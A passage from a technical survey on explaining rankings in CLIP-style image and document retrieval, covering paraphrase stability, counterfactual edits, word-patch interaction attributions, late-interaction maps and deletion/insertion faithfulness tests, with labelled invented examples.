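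Cheng, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Dual-encoder Vision-language Models for Paraphrased Retrieval*, measured how much this matters. They collected 4,155 pairs of captions that human judges rated identical in meaning and compared the top ten results for the two captions in each pair. Their measure is the average overlap

AO@k = (1/k) Σ_d |L_d ∩ L′_d| / d

where L_d and L′_d are the first d results of the two searches and d runs from 1 to k. For the lists A, B, C and B, A, C, the overlaps at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1 and 1, so the average is 0.67. Agreement at the top counts most, because the first results appear in every term.

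CLIP's average overlap fell from 67.0% with 5,000 images to 52.8% with about 128,000, although the captions, the model and the scores of the original 5,000 images stayed the same. A developer who tests edits on a small demonstration collection will therefore probably see steadier ranks than users of the full collection.

Reporting scores beside ranks would make these effects visible. InfoCIR computes a similarity score for every image, but its grid shows only ranks. Dravilas and colleagues took the grid's colour coding partly from *RankExplorer*, which they describe as showing rank shifts under prompt edits. But Shi, Cui and colleagues (2012) designed RankExplorer for changes over time, such as changes in how often people search for each of thousands of words. They observed that analysts want the absolute numbers as well as the ranks, so they combined both in one view.

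### Smaller edits from text search

InfoCIR's grid also draws on counterfactual explanation in text search, which looks for the smallest edit that changes a ranking. *CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool for this. In its example, a fake news article ranks third for "covid outbreak". The tool takes distinctive words from the article and tries adding one to the query, then two, and so on. "Covid outbreak 5G" raises the article to second place and "covid outbreak 5G microchip" raises it to first. Each query adds one word to the previous one, so the user can see what "microchip" contributes once "5G" is there.

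CREDENCE can also edit the document. Removing the two sentences that mention both "covid" and "outbreak" drops the article to rank 11, out of the top ten. A separate page lets users make their own edits and marks the resulting moves with coloured arrows. The page compares the edited article only with the other articles in the top eleven, so rank 11 is the lowest possible result, even if the article would have fallen to rank 500 in the full collection. *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models* (2024) instead looks for words that would raise a document's rank if added.

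Xu, Lamba and colleagues (2023), in *CFE2*, edit the query to reverse a chosen pair of results. Given a document d that ranks above d′, their method looks for a new query q′ with

rel(q′, d′) > rel(q′, d)

where rel is the search engine's relevance score. It masks the most important word of the query, and a language model that also reads d′ suggests replacements. If none of them reverses the pair, the method masks one more word and tries again. Among the queries that succeed, it returns the most fluent. It needs only the engine's scores. Xu and colleagues chose pairs because even a minor edit can bring up a completely different list, which makes explaining the whole list impractical.

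Keeping the new query close in meaning to the old one makes it easier to understand but creates a problem when two results are nearly tied. If result A scores 0.001 higher than result B, replacing a word with a synonym may be enough to reverse them. That edit would be small, fluent and successful, but the user would learn only that A and B had almost the same score.

### A fairer test of a word

Synonyms can do more than reverse near ties. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, changing "kid" to "child" in "A young kid is holding a box of pizza" replaces all but one of CLIP's top results. Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, measured the effect on captions such as "A photo of a young female academic". This is the share of the top 100 images that stayed in the top 100 after each change:

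| Change to the caption | Share kept |
|---|---|
| "an image of" becomes "a picture of" | 89% |
| "an image of" removed | 79% |
| Synonym for one attribute | 70% or 74% |
| Synonyms for both attributes | 63% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 64% |

Paraphrasing the queries with a language model, which was told to add and omit nothing, replaced more than a third of the top 100 results. Some of the synonyms may not mean exactly the same thing, and the collection contains many images that differ mainly in attributes such as age or gender, which probably makes its ranks less stable than usual. Schlegel and colleagues also report correlations below 0.05 between the full rankings, which would make them almost unrelated. Those correlations are hard to reconcile with the overlaps, especially since the correlation is lower for the trivial change from "image" to "picture" than for full paraphrases.

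A rank change therefore needs to be compared with the changes that harmless rewording produces. A stronger version of InfoCIR's grid would change one word at a time, include several paraphrases of the original text, and print the scores of the marked image and a fixed rival. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Text | Marked image | Rival | Lead | Rank of marked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
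| a red apple | 0.262 | 0.270 | −0.008 | 12 |
| an apple that is red | 0.259 | 0.265 | −0.006 | 9 |
| a red-coloured apple | 0.266 | 0.276 | −0.010 | 15 |
| a crimson apple | 0.281 | 0.275 | +0.006 | 2 |

The three phrasings of the query for a red apple put the marked image between rank 9 and rank 15, so a gain of three places would mean little. "Crimson" moves it well outside that range. The paraphrases also show that both score and rank are necessary, because the two can move in opposite directions. "An apple that is red" lowers the marked image's score but improves its rank, while "a red-coloured apple" raises its score but worsens its rank.

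To check that the effect comes from "crimson" and not from one particular sentence, the tool could make the same swap in the paraphrases, as in "an apple that is crimson". If the marked image rises each time, there is much stronger evidence that the word is responsible, though only for this reference image and this collection. The extra searches would take little computation, because only the text changes.

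### Editing a retrieved image

The same approach works for images. A program can hide a region of one result, encode the altered image and rank it again. Only that image's score changes, so it drops one place for each image whose score lies between its old and new scores.

Suppose image P from the collection above, at rank 5 with a score of 0.300, shows an apple in a bowl. If hiding the bowl lowers the score by 0.010, P might drop to rank 9. If hiding the apple lowers it by 0.100, P falls to around rank 1,250. The second drop in score is ten times the first, but P loses about 300 times as many places, so scores should appear beside the ranks here too.

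Hiding a region in only one image also means ranking an altered image against intact ones. To explain why A ranks above B, it is fairer to hide the corresponding regions in both. In the earlier mug example, hiding both the table and the counter would remove A's 0.01 lead, leaving the two images tied.

Replacing a region can be more informative than hiding it. For image classifiers, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) looks for the fewest regions of one image that must be replaced with regions from another to change the predicted class. It replaces cells in the network's grid of late features rather than pixels. In a search, a similar method could copy parts of A's wooden table into B and count how many it takes for B to overtake A.

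Image generators can make the edit look natural. *RePair* (2026) starts with an image that a search returned by mistake, writes an instruction for correcting it, and has a diffusion model produce several edited versions, aiming to change only the attribute that caused the error. RePair uses the results as training examples, but they could also serve as explanations. If B overtook A when given a wooden surface, the surface would be a good candidate for why B had ranked lower. The tool would have to check what else the generator changed, because a slightly brighter mug could close a gap of 0.01. Dravilas and colleagues list edits to the reference image as future work for InfoCIR, and those edits would need the same check.

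## Which word was matched with which region?

Editing a query tests its words and editing an image tests its regions, but a match involves one of each. Suppose someone searches for "red mug" and the top result shows a red mug in front of a red curtain. The overlay is bright on the mug, and both words have tall bars. The model may still have matched "red" with the curtain. Here are two invented accounts of the same score:

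| Contribution | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "red" with the mug | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| "red" with the curtain | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| "mug" with the mug | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| "mug" with the curtain | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Bar for "red" | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Bar for "mug" | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Heat on the mug | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Heat on the curtain | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The bars and the overlay are the same in both accounts. In the second, though, most of the bar for "red" comes from the curtain, and the photo would probably have scored almost as well with a white mug.

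The totals aren't enough to determine which word was matched with which region, because there are far more word-patch pairs than totals. A six-word query and 49 patches make 294 pairs, while the bars and the overlay together give only 55 totals. Drawing the overlay for "red" alone doesn't help much either, because it explains the score of a different query.

The evidence lies in pairs because the score is a product. With the image vector v and the query vector t scaled to length 1, the score is v · t. If v were simply a sum of patch vectors v_i, and t a sum of word vectors t_j, the score would be

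s = Σ_i Σ_j v_i · t_j

with one term for every patch and word. Real encoders mix their inputs in many layers, so nobody can read these terms off directly. An interaction attribution is a method that estimates them. Overlays and word bars are first-order attributions, which give each patch or word a single number.

### Integrated Jacobians

Moeller and colleagues derive a table of pairs for any dual encoder that supplies gradients. Let g(a) be the vector of image a and h(b) the vector of query b, so that the score is f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b). The baseline inputs are a black image r_a and a row of padding tokens r_b. The derivation starts from four scores:

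f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

The two subtractions remove the query's score with an empty image and the image's score with an empty query. Each also removes the score of the empty pair, so the last term adds it back once. With invented scores, 0.31 − 0.18 − 0.20 + 0.17 = 0.10, which is the part of the score that needs both a real image and a real query.

A dot product multiplies out like ordinary brackets, so the four terms equal

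[g(a) − g(r_a)] · [h(b) − h(r_b)]

The first bracket is how far the image vector moves when the black image turns into the real one, and the second is the same for the text. Each movement can now be divided among the inputs with integrated gradients, the method that averages slopes along a path from the baseline. The output here is a vector instead of a single score, so there is one slope for every combination of an output entry k and an input entry i. A table of such slopes is called a Jacobian, and its average along the path is the integrated Jacobian:

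J^a_ki = ∫₀¹ ∂g_k(r_a + α(a − r_a))/∂x_i dα

Multiplying it by the distance from the baseline recovers the whole movement:

g_k(a) − g_k(r_a) = Σ_i J^a_ki (a − r_a)_i

The text side works the same way. Putting both sums into the product of the brackets gives one term for each pair of inputs:

A_ij = Σ_k (a − r_a)_i J^a_ki J^b_kj (b − r_b)_j

Each patch and each word is a vector with hundreds of entries, so a program adds up the terms for each word-patch pair to make a table with one number per pair. The row for "red" gives a heatmap for that word within the full query. A user can also draw a box around the curtain and add up the columns for the patches inside it, which gives a bar for each word.

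The derivation works only because neither encoder sees the other's input. It can't explain a reranker, which reads the query and the image together.

Moeller and colleagues average over 50 points along each path. They start from vectors in a late layer of each encoder because going back to the pixels and the original word vectors takes a great deal of computation. As with word scores taken from upper layers, the score for "red" and a mug patch therefore applies to two positions in the network, and some of the information in the vector at the mug patch's position may have come from the curtain.

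### An image's score with an empty caption

Apart from numerical error, the numbers in the table add up to the four-term expression. Moeller and colleagues then assume that the three scores with an empty input are close to zero, so that the table approximately divides up the whole score. For a ranking, one of these three scores matters more than the others. Call the totals of the tables for images A and B T_A and T_B. Then

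T_A − T_B = (s_A − s_B) − [f(A, r_b) − f(B, r_b)]

The score of the query with a black image and the score of the empty pair are the same for both images, so they cancel. The score with an empty caption, f(A, r_b), depends on the image and stays. Some images may lie closer than others to the empty caption, which gives them a head start in every search. In this invented example, the head start decides the order:

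| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the query | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Score with an empty caption | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Query with a black image | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Empty caption with a black image | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Total of the pair table | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Image A ranks first, but image B has the stronger word-region matches, so comparing the two tables wouldn't show which words and regions put A ahead.

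Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, also leave out the baseline scores, citing earlier evidence that approximate and exact attributions agree very well. The approximation may be good enough for seeing where a word's heat falls in one image, but this evidence doesn't show that the dropped scores are equal across images, and a difference of 0.01 can decide a rank. A tool could print each image's score with the empty caption beside its table, which takes one extra text encoding for the whole collection.

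### Do the pairs fit the pictures?

To test the tables, Moeller and colleagues took about 3,500 MS COCO photos with captions that mention an object appearing once in the picture. They computed the heatmap for the object's name and compared it with the box human annotators had drawn around the object. The table gives the results for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | Brightest patch inside the box | Median share of positive values inside the box |
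|---|---|---|
| Cosines of final patch and word vectors | 21.4% | 18.1% |
| Cosines of earlier vectors | 38.1% | 29.8% |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 27.9% |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 38.6% |
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0% | 72.3% |

Interaction-CAM, which Sammani and colleagues proposed, is a simplified version of the same method. It uses the slope at one point instead of 50 and replaces both baselines with zeros. Gradient times input simplifies integrated gradients in the same way for single words.

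InteractionLIME, by Joukovsky and colleagues (2023), doesn't use gradients. It hides random words and patches, records the scores, and fits a simple formula

φ = Σ_i Σ_j z_i W_ij z_j + c

where z_i is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 otherwise, z_j is the same for word j, and the weights W_ij form the table. No code was available, so Moeller and colleagues wrote their own version, with 1,000 samples per pair. It did about as well as integrated Jacobians, or slightly better, at finding the words whose removal lowers the score, but poorly on patches. They suspect that there were too few samples for so many patches. With ten words and 200 patches, the formula has 2,000 weights to fit from 1,000 scores, so this seems likely.

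A low result can also come from the model itself. For a CLIP model trained on the public LAION collection, the brightest patch fell inside the box only 63.3% of the time. After extra training on COCO captions, with no information about boxes, this rose to 83.2%. Results also vary widely by object. In the LAION model before the extra training, an average of 92% of the positive values for "sheep" fell inside the box, against 7% for "snowboard". The test can't distinguish a poor explanation from a model that matches "snowboard" with the snow. About half of the clearest failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and offices, whose objects usually appear together.

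### Negative pairs and altered captions

Overlays often leave out evidence against a match, but the pair table keeps it as negative numbers. To check whether these numbers make sense, Moeller and colleagues used photos of two different objects that the caption also mentions, such as a dog and a bench. The number was positive in 97.1% of cases for a word and its own object, and negative in 65.6% of cases for a word and the other object. That second figure rose to 70.1% after training on COCO.

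CLIP often gives mismatched pairs a negative value, but about a third of them scored zero or higher. So a single positive cell is weak evidence that the model identified the region as the thing the word names. Shankar and colleagues discard all negative values because they are "generally considered to be unreliable", and say that this worked best in their tests.

For a more direct check, Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. They recorded how this changed the whole score and the number linking the replaced word to the original object's box.

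| Captions | Score fell | Number for the box fell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 COCO captions, altered by hand | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Hard Negative Captions, altered automatically | 89.1% | 74.1% |

On the automatic captions, the two columns differ by 15 percentage points, so in at least 15% of these cases the score fell but the number for the object's box did not. The loss must appear elsewhere in the table or in the scores that the table leaves out, so someone who looked only at the wrong word and its object would miss it. It could show up in the rows for neighbouring words, because a new word also changes how the text encoder represents them.

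A word's row can also show high scores for an object that the word doesn't name. Shankar and colleagues used 18 pictures from a well-known psychology experiment in which people who heard "the boy will eat" tended to look at a cake before anyone mentioned it, while people who heard "the boy will move" tended to look at several movable things. The CLIP tables showed a similar pattern. In all four models, when the researchers added up the rows for the words heard so far, the target object's lead over the other objects was larger after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move".

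They compute these rows by dividing up the score of the complete sentence, so its last word, "cake", can affect the numbers in the row for "eat". They argue that CLIP's text encoder can't use later words, which is true of the vector at "eat", but the sentence's score depends on every word. Both versions of the sentence end in the same word, which makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it.

### FIxLIP: hiding words and patches together

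Baniecki and colleagues fill in the table by experiment, using FIxLIP, a method they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It uses the same cooperative game as the Banzhaf values for single words, but the players include image patches as well as words. The method hides a patch by setting its pixels to zero after the usual rescaling.

If ν(M) is the score with the set M visible, FIxLIP looks for the numbers e that best reproduce it through

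ν̂(M) = e₀ + Σ_i e_i + Σ_{i<j} e_ij

where both sums cover only players in M. Besides word-patch pairs, the second sum includes pairs of words and pairs of patches. The fit minimises

Σ_M p^|M| (1 − p)^(n−|M|) [ν(M) − ν̂(M)]²

where n is the number of players. The solution gives the weighted Banzhaf interactions.

Here p is the probability that a player stays visible. An image with 196 patches and a text with 30 tokens have 226 players, of which about 158 stay visible at p = 0.7 and about 68 at p = 0.3. In the experiments, p = 0.7 gave better predictions when less than half of the input was missing, and p = 0.3 did when more was missing. The table for the same image and query can change with p, so a display should show the value of p used.

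Choosing each player independently also greatly reduces the number of encodings needed. A program can draw image masks and text masks independently, encode each masked version once, and compare every image version with every text version. A thousand masked images and a thousand masked texts take 2,000 encodings and give a million scores. Baniecki and colleagues couldn't do this for Shapley interactions, because it is unknown whether the Shapley weights split into an image part and a text part.

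The million scores hold less information than a million independent ones because each masked image appears in a thousand of them. The estimate of the fitting error is still correct on average, but in this example the proven bound on its variance equals the variance from only 500 independent scores. In practice, model time fell by a factor of more than 20 and total time by a factor of about 5.

The method still takes a lot of computation. With 226 players there are 25,425 pairs, and 19,110 of them link two patches. A program can reduce the total to 2,556 by keeping only the 72 most influential players, or to 5,880 by keeping only the word-patch pairs. The main experiments used 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) scores for each explanation. For 49 patches and ten words, this takes roughly 7,100 masked images and 300 masked texts. Integrated Jacobians need far fewer runs but a lot of memory. When Baniecki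 and colleagues tried the published code on ViT-B/16, it ran out of memory for texts of more than 24 tokens.

### Four photos in one image

Baniecki and colleagues designed a test that scores pairs of words and photos. They combined four ImageNet photos into one image, for example a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and wrote a text that named one to four of the objects. The test gives credit for positive numbers between a word and its own photo, and for negative numbers between a word and the other photos. A method's score is this credit divided by the total size of all the numbers, ignoring signs. The table gives average scores over 500 inputs for CLIP ViT-B/32.

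| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME (attention propagation) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, four variants | 0.78–0.83 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The first-order methods' scores fall steadily as objects are added, mostly because each method produces one overlay for the whole text. If the text is "banana cat", a perfect overlay highlights both photos, so half of its heat lies on the wrong photo for each word. An overlay without negative values can therefore score only about 0.5. With four objects the limit is about 0.25, close to what Grad-ECLIP and GAME score. The test shows a limit of all single overlays more than a fault in these two methods.

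The paper's random baseline of 0.25 suits methods that produce only positive numbers, but a table of numbers with random signs would score about 0.5, because half of the signs would be right by chance. Both interaction methods also score well above 0.5. However, the images are easy. Each object has a quarter of the picture to itself and every word in the text is a noun, so the test doesn't include cases like a red mug in front of a red curtain.

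### Why the sharper table predicts scores less well

Integrated Jacobians do best in the photo test when there are several objects, but FIxLIP clearly beats them in deletion and insertion tests. In these tests, Baniecki and colleagues use each explanation to choose which words and patches to keep to get the highest or lowest score, then measure the actual score. The photo test looks only at word-patch pairs, while predicting a score also means accounting for everything else that affects it.

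Suppose the text is "mug" and two patches show the left and right halves of the mug:

| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.20 |
| Left half | 0.29 |
| Right half | 0.29 |
| Both halves | 0.31 |

The two halves are largely redundant. A table with only word-patch pairs has to split the gain of 0.11 between them, 0.055 each, so it predicts a score of 0.255 when one half is hidden, but the actual score is 0.29. FIxLIP can also assign a value to the pair of halves. With 0.09 for each half and −0.07 for the pair, it reproduces all four scores.

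FIxLIP's terms for single patches and words also matter. A patch may raise the score whatever the text is, and the four-term expression starts by subtracting this kind of contribution. Baniecki and colleagues say the missing terms probably explain the weak deletion results, though they didn't test this by adding the terms. The deletion test also favours FIxLIP because it hides inputs the same way FIxLIP's fitting does. When Moeller and colleagues deleted only patches and left the text whole, their method beat Interaction-CAM, InteractionLIME and the cosine tables, but they didn't compare it with FIxLIP.

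FIxLIP measures interactions only between pairs, and Baniecki and colleagues list larger groups as future work. For "red mug", if the model matches "red" only to things that also match "mug", the effect depends on two words and a patch together. The score for "red" and the mug patch can show only an average of that effect.

### Grids that don't add up to the score

A table built by comparing every final word vector with every final patch vector takes much less computation. Khan and Lee (2026) draw heatmaps for single words this way in *What does CLIP see per token?* They average the maps from 25 slightly shifted copies of the image and suppress the weaker values. On ImageNet-S, a set of images with object outlines, the brightest point fell on the object in 77.5% of cases, compared with 57.5% for CLIP Surgery.

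The grid can't be a decomposition of the CLIP score, although they describe it as one, because CLIP computes its score from only the two summary tokens, which the method discards. The plain grid also did worst in the test by Moeller and colleagues, at 21.4%. The shifted copies may explain part of the gap. The test images may also explain part of it, since finding an object from its class name is easier than finding one of several objects from a word in a caption.

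A grid can even contain correct information that barely affects the ranking. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) tests searches that specify which of two objects is on the left. CLIP's own score was higher for the correct arrangement than for the reverse 51.0% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding a term that compares the centres of patch relevance for the two object names raised this to 83.9%. Someone who saw the heat for "cup" to the left of the heat for "plate" might conclude that CLIP had used the word "left", but its score hardly depends on the arrangement.

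One response is to build the score from the grid. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) does this because CLIP's summary vectors tend to mix up the attributes of different objects, as in "a yellow cylinder and a red cube". It doesn't retrain CLIP. For each word, it averages the cosines with the best-matching patches, and then it averages over the words.

### When the table is the score

Late-interaction models work this way from the start. They encode the query and the image separately but keep a vector for every word and every patch. ColPali, a model for searching scanned pages and other documents, keeps 1,024 patch vectors per page. It scores a page by

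S = Σ_i max_j (q_i · d_j)

where q_i is the vector of word i and d_j the vector of patch j. Each word counts only its best match. *Do All Visual Tokens Matter Equally?* (2026) uses the same rule, averaged over the words, to search images, with words that can match objects, attributes or regions.

No baseline input, gradient or sampling is necessary here, since the program has already computed the table to get the score. The sum over words also makes it easy to explain a ranking. Here are invented best matches for "red mug on a wooden table", with the red mug on wood in A and on steel in B:

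| Word | Best match in A | Best match in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.62 (mug) | 0.64 (mug) | −0.02 |
| mug | 0.71 (mug) | 0.71 (mug) | 0 |
| wooden | 0.55 (table) | 0.38 (counter) | 0.17 |
| table | 0.58 (table) | 0.49 (counter) | 0.09 |
| on, a | 0.60 together | 0.60 together | 0 |
| Score | 3.06 | 2.82 | 0.24 |

The last column splits A's lead exactly among the words, and the winning patches show which region of each image matched each word. The images can be compared word by word even though they share no pixels. "Mug" is the best-matched word in both images but contributes nothing to the lead.

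*ViSAR* (2026) chooses how many pages to retrieve for a question. It collects every query token's best matches on each page and looks for the tokens that distinguish the pages.

An averaging model such as EmbeddingGemma 2 comes close to this. If only linear steps follow the averaging, its score is a weighted sum of all word-patch products, so the table is again exact. But every patch then contributes a little, so there is no single winning region.

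### Reading late-interaction maps

An exact record of which patch matched each word can still mislead about where things are in the picture. *Beyond Patch Aggregation* (2025) points out that ColPali's patch vectors carry context from the rest of the page. For example, the best match for "wooden" could be a patch on the mug's handle whose vector has picked up information about the table. The model did use that patch's vector, even though the wood is elsewhere in the picture.

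*NeoMME* (2026), a model for searching documents, comes with maps of this kind. For the question "Which hour of the day had the highest overall electricity generation in 2019?", the map for the word "hour" highlights a chart's title, the label of its horizontal axis and the numbered hours. The paper warns that some of the positions that can be the best match don't correspond to any place on the page, so a map can't show them when they are. It also warns that background patches can respond strongly, because Vision Transformers sometimes use them to store information about the whole image. The paper therefore treats the map as a "qualitative diagnostic".

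As *ColMate* (2025) notes, the patch grid can also split a printed word across patches, so a query word may have no single patch that matches it.

The maximum also doesn't show how close the other regions' scores were. If "red" scores 0.62 on the mug and 0.61 on the curtain, only the mug counts, though a tiny change would move the match to the curtain. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (Edy, Conti and Macé, 2026) studied the scores below the maximum in text search and found no general pattern across 13 datasets that would have corrected the failed searches. It also found that models whose tokens can use only earlier tokens favour long texts, because each added token may match better and can never lower the score.

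Georgiou (2025), in *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation*, measured whether such maps find the right place. The 1,619 test questions were about pages of scientific papers, and a box on the page marked the passage or figure that held the answer. A text-recognition program divided each page into regions, and the map ranked them. The top region matched the box if their shared area was at least half of their combined area. With the model ColQwen3-4B, this happened in 59.7% of cases, compared with about 6.7% for a random choice. The model's match rate was 75.5% for computer science papers and 28.7% for mathematics papers, where the relevant regions are often small.

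The map is at fault in 238 of the 652 failures, or 37%. In 165 of these, the method had selected a suitable region but ranked another one above it. The other 73 were wrong selections. Georgiou attributes 85% of failures to the text-recognition program, which hadn't produced a suitable region, but that percentage is based on only 487 failures and leaves out the 165 ranking errors.

Georgiou's maps also differ from the table used to compute the score. They colour each patch by its best match with any query word, but the score counts only the best patch for each word, so a bright patch can have added nothing to it. The maps show where a page resembles the query. To learn which word matched which region, a user needs a separate map for each word, with the best-matching patch marked.

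Compression makes even those maps coarser. An uncompressed page takes up about 1.5 megabytes in the smaller *NeoMME* model. Merging similar vectors until an eighth remain and storing each number as a single bit reduces this to 6 kilobytes and keeps 95% of the search quality. The winning vector may then represent about eight patches, which could include both the mug and the curtain.

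## How faithful are the explanations to the model?

Deletion and insertion tests measure how well an overlay shows what an image's score depends on. If the overlay is accurate, removing the pixels it highlights most brightly should lower the score quickly, and adding them to an empty image should raise it quickly. Most of the evidence about which explanation methods are faithful to CLIP comes from these tests, but the results depend heavily on details such as where the test stops.

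### Two curves and their difference

A deletion test starts with the whole image and removes pixels in the order in which the overlay ranks them, brightest first. After each step, the program checks how well the model still does its task. An insertion test uses the same order but starts with an empty image and adds the pixels. Zhao and colleagues average each curve over its N steps and subtract one average from the other:

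Deletion = (1/N) Σ_n Acc_del(n)

Insertion = (1/N) Σ_n Acc_ins(n)

IMD = Insertion − Deletion

Acc_del(n) and Acc_ins(n) are the model's accuracy after n steps of deletion and insertion, respectively, or its recall at k for search tasks. A faithful overlay should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score, and therefore a high IMD (insertion minus deletion).

This invented example has four steps, each removing or adding 12.5% of the pixels. Recall at 1 is 0.40 with whole images.

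| Pixels removed or added | Deletion, overlay's order | Insertion, overlay's order | Deletion, random order | Insertion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 37.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The overlay's IMD is 0.17 − 0.16 = 0.01, and the random order's is 0.09 − 0.29 = −0.20. An IMD near zero is far better than chance here because the curves stop halfway. Up to that point, the deletion test leaves at least half of the image visible and the insertion test shows at most half, so the deletion score tends to be higher whatever the order. If both curves ran to the end, a random order would score close to zero, because its deletion curve would be roughly its insertion curve in reverse.

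Zhao and colleagues also stop halfway, after 100 steps of 0.5% each, and don't report results for a random order. Their IMD values are therefore informative only for comparing methods, and a negative value doesn't mean that a method is worse than guessing.

### Removing pixels during a search

The experiment closest to real use is an image search on MS COCO. For each caption, a method draws an overlay on the matching image. The program alters the image step by step in the order the overlay gives, replaces the original with the altered version, and records how often searching with a caption still finds its image. Recall at 1 changes only when the matching image gains or loses first place, so this test measures ranks rather than scores.

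The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for CLIP ViT-B/16. The last column comes from a classification test on ImageNet, in which CLIP picks one of 1,000 class names for each of 50,000 photos. Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers and ignores the query. M2IB searches for a compressed version of the features that keeps the information needed to match the image and text.

| Method | Deletion, image search | Insertion, image search | IMD, image search | IMD, ImageNet |
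|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.125 | 0.158 | 0.033 | 0.137 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| GAME (attention propagation) | 0.171 | 0.154 | −0.017 | 0.025 |
| M2IB | 0.179 | 0.147 | −0.033 | −0.028 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.179 | 0.142 | −0.037 | 0.070 |
| Raw attention | 0.171 | 0.125 | −0.046 | −0.134 |
| Rollout | 0.195 | 0.129 | −0.065 | −0.128 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.172 | 0.103 | −0.069 | −0.074 |

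Grad-ECLIP comes first in both tests, but its IMD is four times as large on ImageNet as in image search. This is probably partly because image search is harder for CLIP, which leaves less recall to lose or regain. For instance, when deletion follows Rollout's ordering, average accuracy is 0.408 on ImageNet, while average recall in image search is 0.195.

The order of the other methods also changes. CLIP Surgery is second on ImageNet but fifth in image search, behind GAME and M2IB. A developer who used the ImageNet results to choose an overlay for a search engine could choose a poor one. Grad-ECLIP's loosened attention weights also matter more in image search. Without them, its IMD falls from 0.137 to 0.118 on ImageNet, but from 0.033 to 0.001 in image search, below MaskCLIP's score.

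The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for Grad-ECLIP's lead in image search at recall 1. These come from comparing two curves, with each step treated as one pair. But neighbouring steps differ by only 0.5% of the pixels, so 100 steps are far from 100 independent measurements. The lead may well be real, but the p-values overstate how certain it is.

The test ranks an altered image against intact ones, so even a good result doesn't show that an overlay explains why image A ranked above image B. The test also evaluates only the order of the pixels, not how the method produced it, so a high IMD doesn't address Cui and Fan's reason for rejecting Grad-ECLIP, which is that it computes its map from an altered model.

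### Removing words

The same test works on captions. Zhao and colleagues delete or add one word at a time, for five steps, and record how often the resulting caption still retrieves its image. The table's last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.100 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| GAME | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.007 |
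| Rollout | 0.122 | 0.105 | −0.017 |
| M2IB | 0.214 | 0.005 | −0.209 |
| Raw attention | 0.284 | 0.007 | −0.277 |

(The paper's own comparison lists an IMD of 0.076 for Grad-ECLIP here and 0.030 for the reverse task, finding captions for an image. The two figures appear to be swapped, because the separate scores and a second table both give about 0.030 for image search and 0.077 for the reverse. The combined figure for M2IB doesn't match its separate scores either.)

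Raw attention identifies the important words very poorly. If the five words with the highest attention weights are removed from a caption, the search still finds the matching image fairly often, and if only those five words are kept, it almost never does. So the end-of-text token attends most strongly to positions that contribute little to finding the image, and a chart of raw attention weights would highlight the wrong words.

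Grad-ECLIP's lead over GAME is smaller, and the p-value of 0.019 for the combined score rests on just five steps. The lead also depends on how many layers the method combines, which Zhao and colleagues tested on the same COCO split. Here are the IMD scores for image search:

| Last layers combined | Image overlay | Word scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | −0.006 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 4 | −0.044 | 0.025 |
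| 8 | −0.183 | 0.030 |
| 10 | −0.141 | 0.028 |
| 12 (all) | −0.147 | 0.013 |

With only the last layer, Grad-ECLIP's word scores would have been less faithful than GAME's. Choosing the best setting on the same data used for the comparison slightly favours Grad-ECLIP. But every setting in the table with two or more layers beats GAME's 0.007, so the result doesn't depend on using eight layers.

For the image overlay, by contrast, combining all twelve layers instead of using only the last lowers the IMD from 0.033 to −0.147, below every method in the earlier comparison. Zhao and colleagues explain that the lower layers hold less information about meaning and may add noise to the map.

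The last-layer map was more faithful in the test than the map of all the layers, but the method's derivation suggests the opposite. The derivation splits the score into one partial score per layer, so a map of all the layers should be a fuller explanation than a map of one if the approximations hold throughout the network. They probably fail in the earlier layers of the image encoder. The reason to trust the last-layer map is therefore the test, not the derivation. If a tool offers the number of layers as a display setting, users could switch from the best map in the comparison to the worst without any warning.

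### Predicting the score of a masked input

A deletion test follows a single path from the full image to a partly empty one. In a stricter test, Baniecki and colleagues hide random sets of words and patches, add up the explanation's values for whatever is still visible, and check whether the sums rank the masked versions in the same order as the model's scores do.

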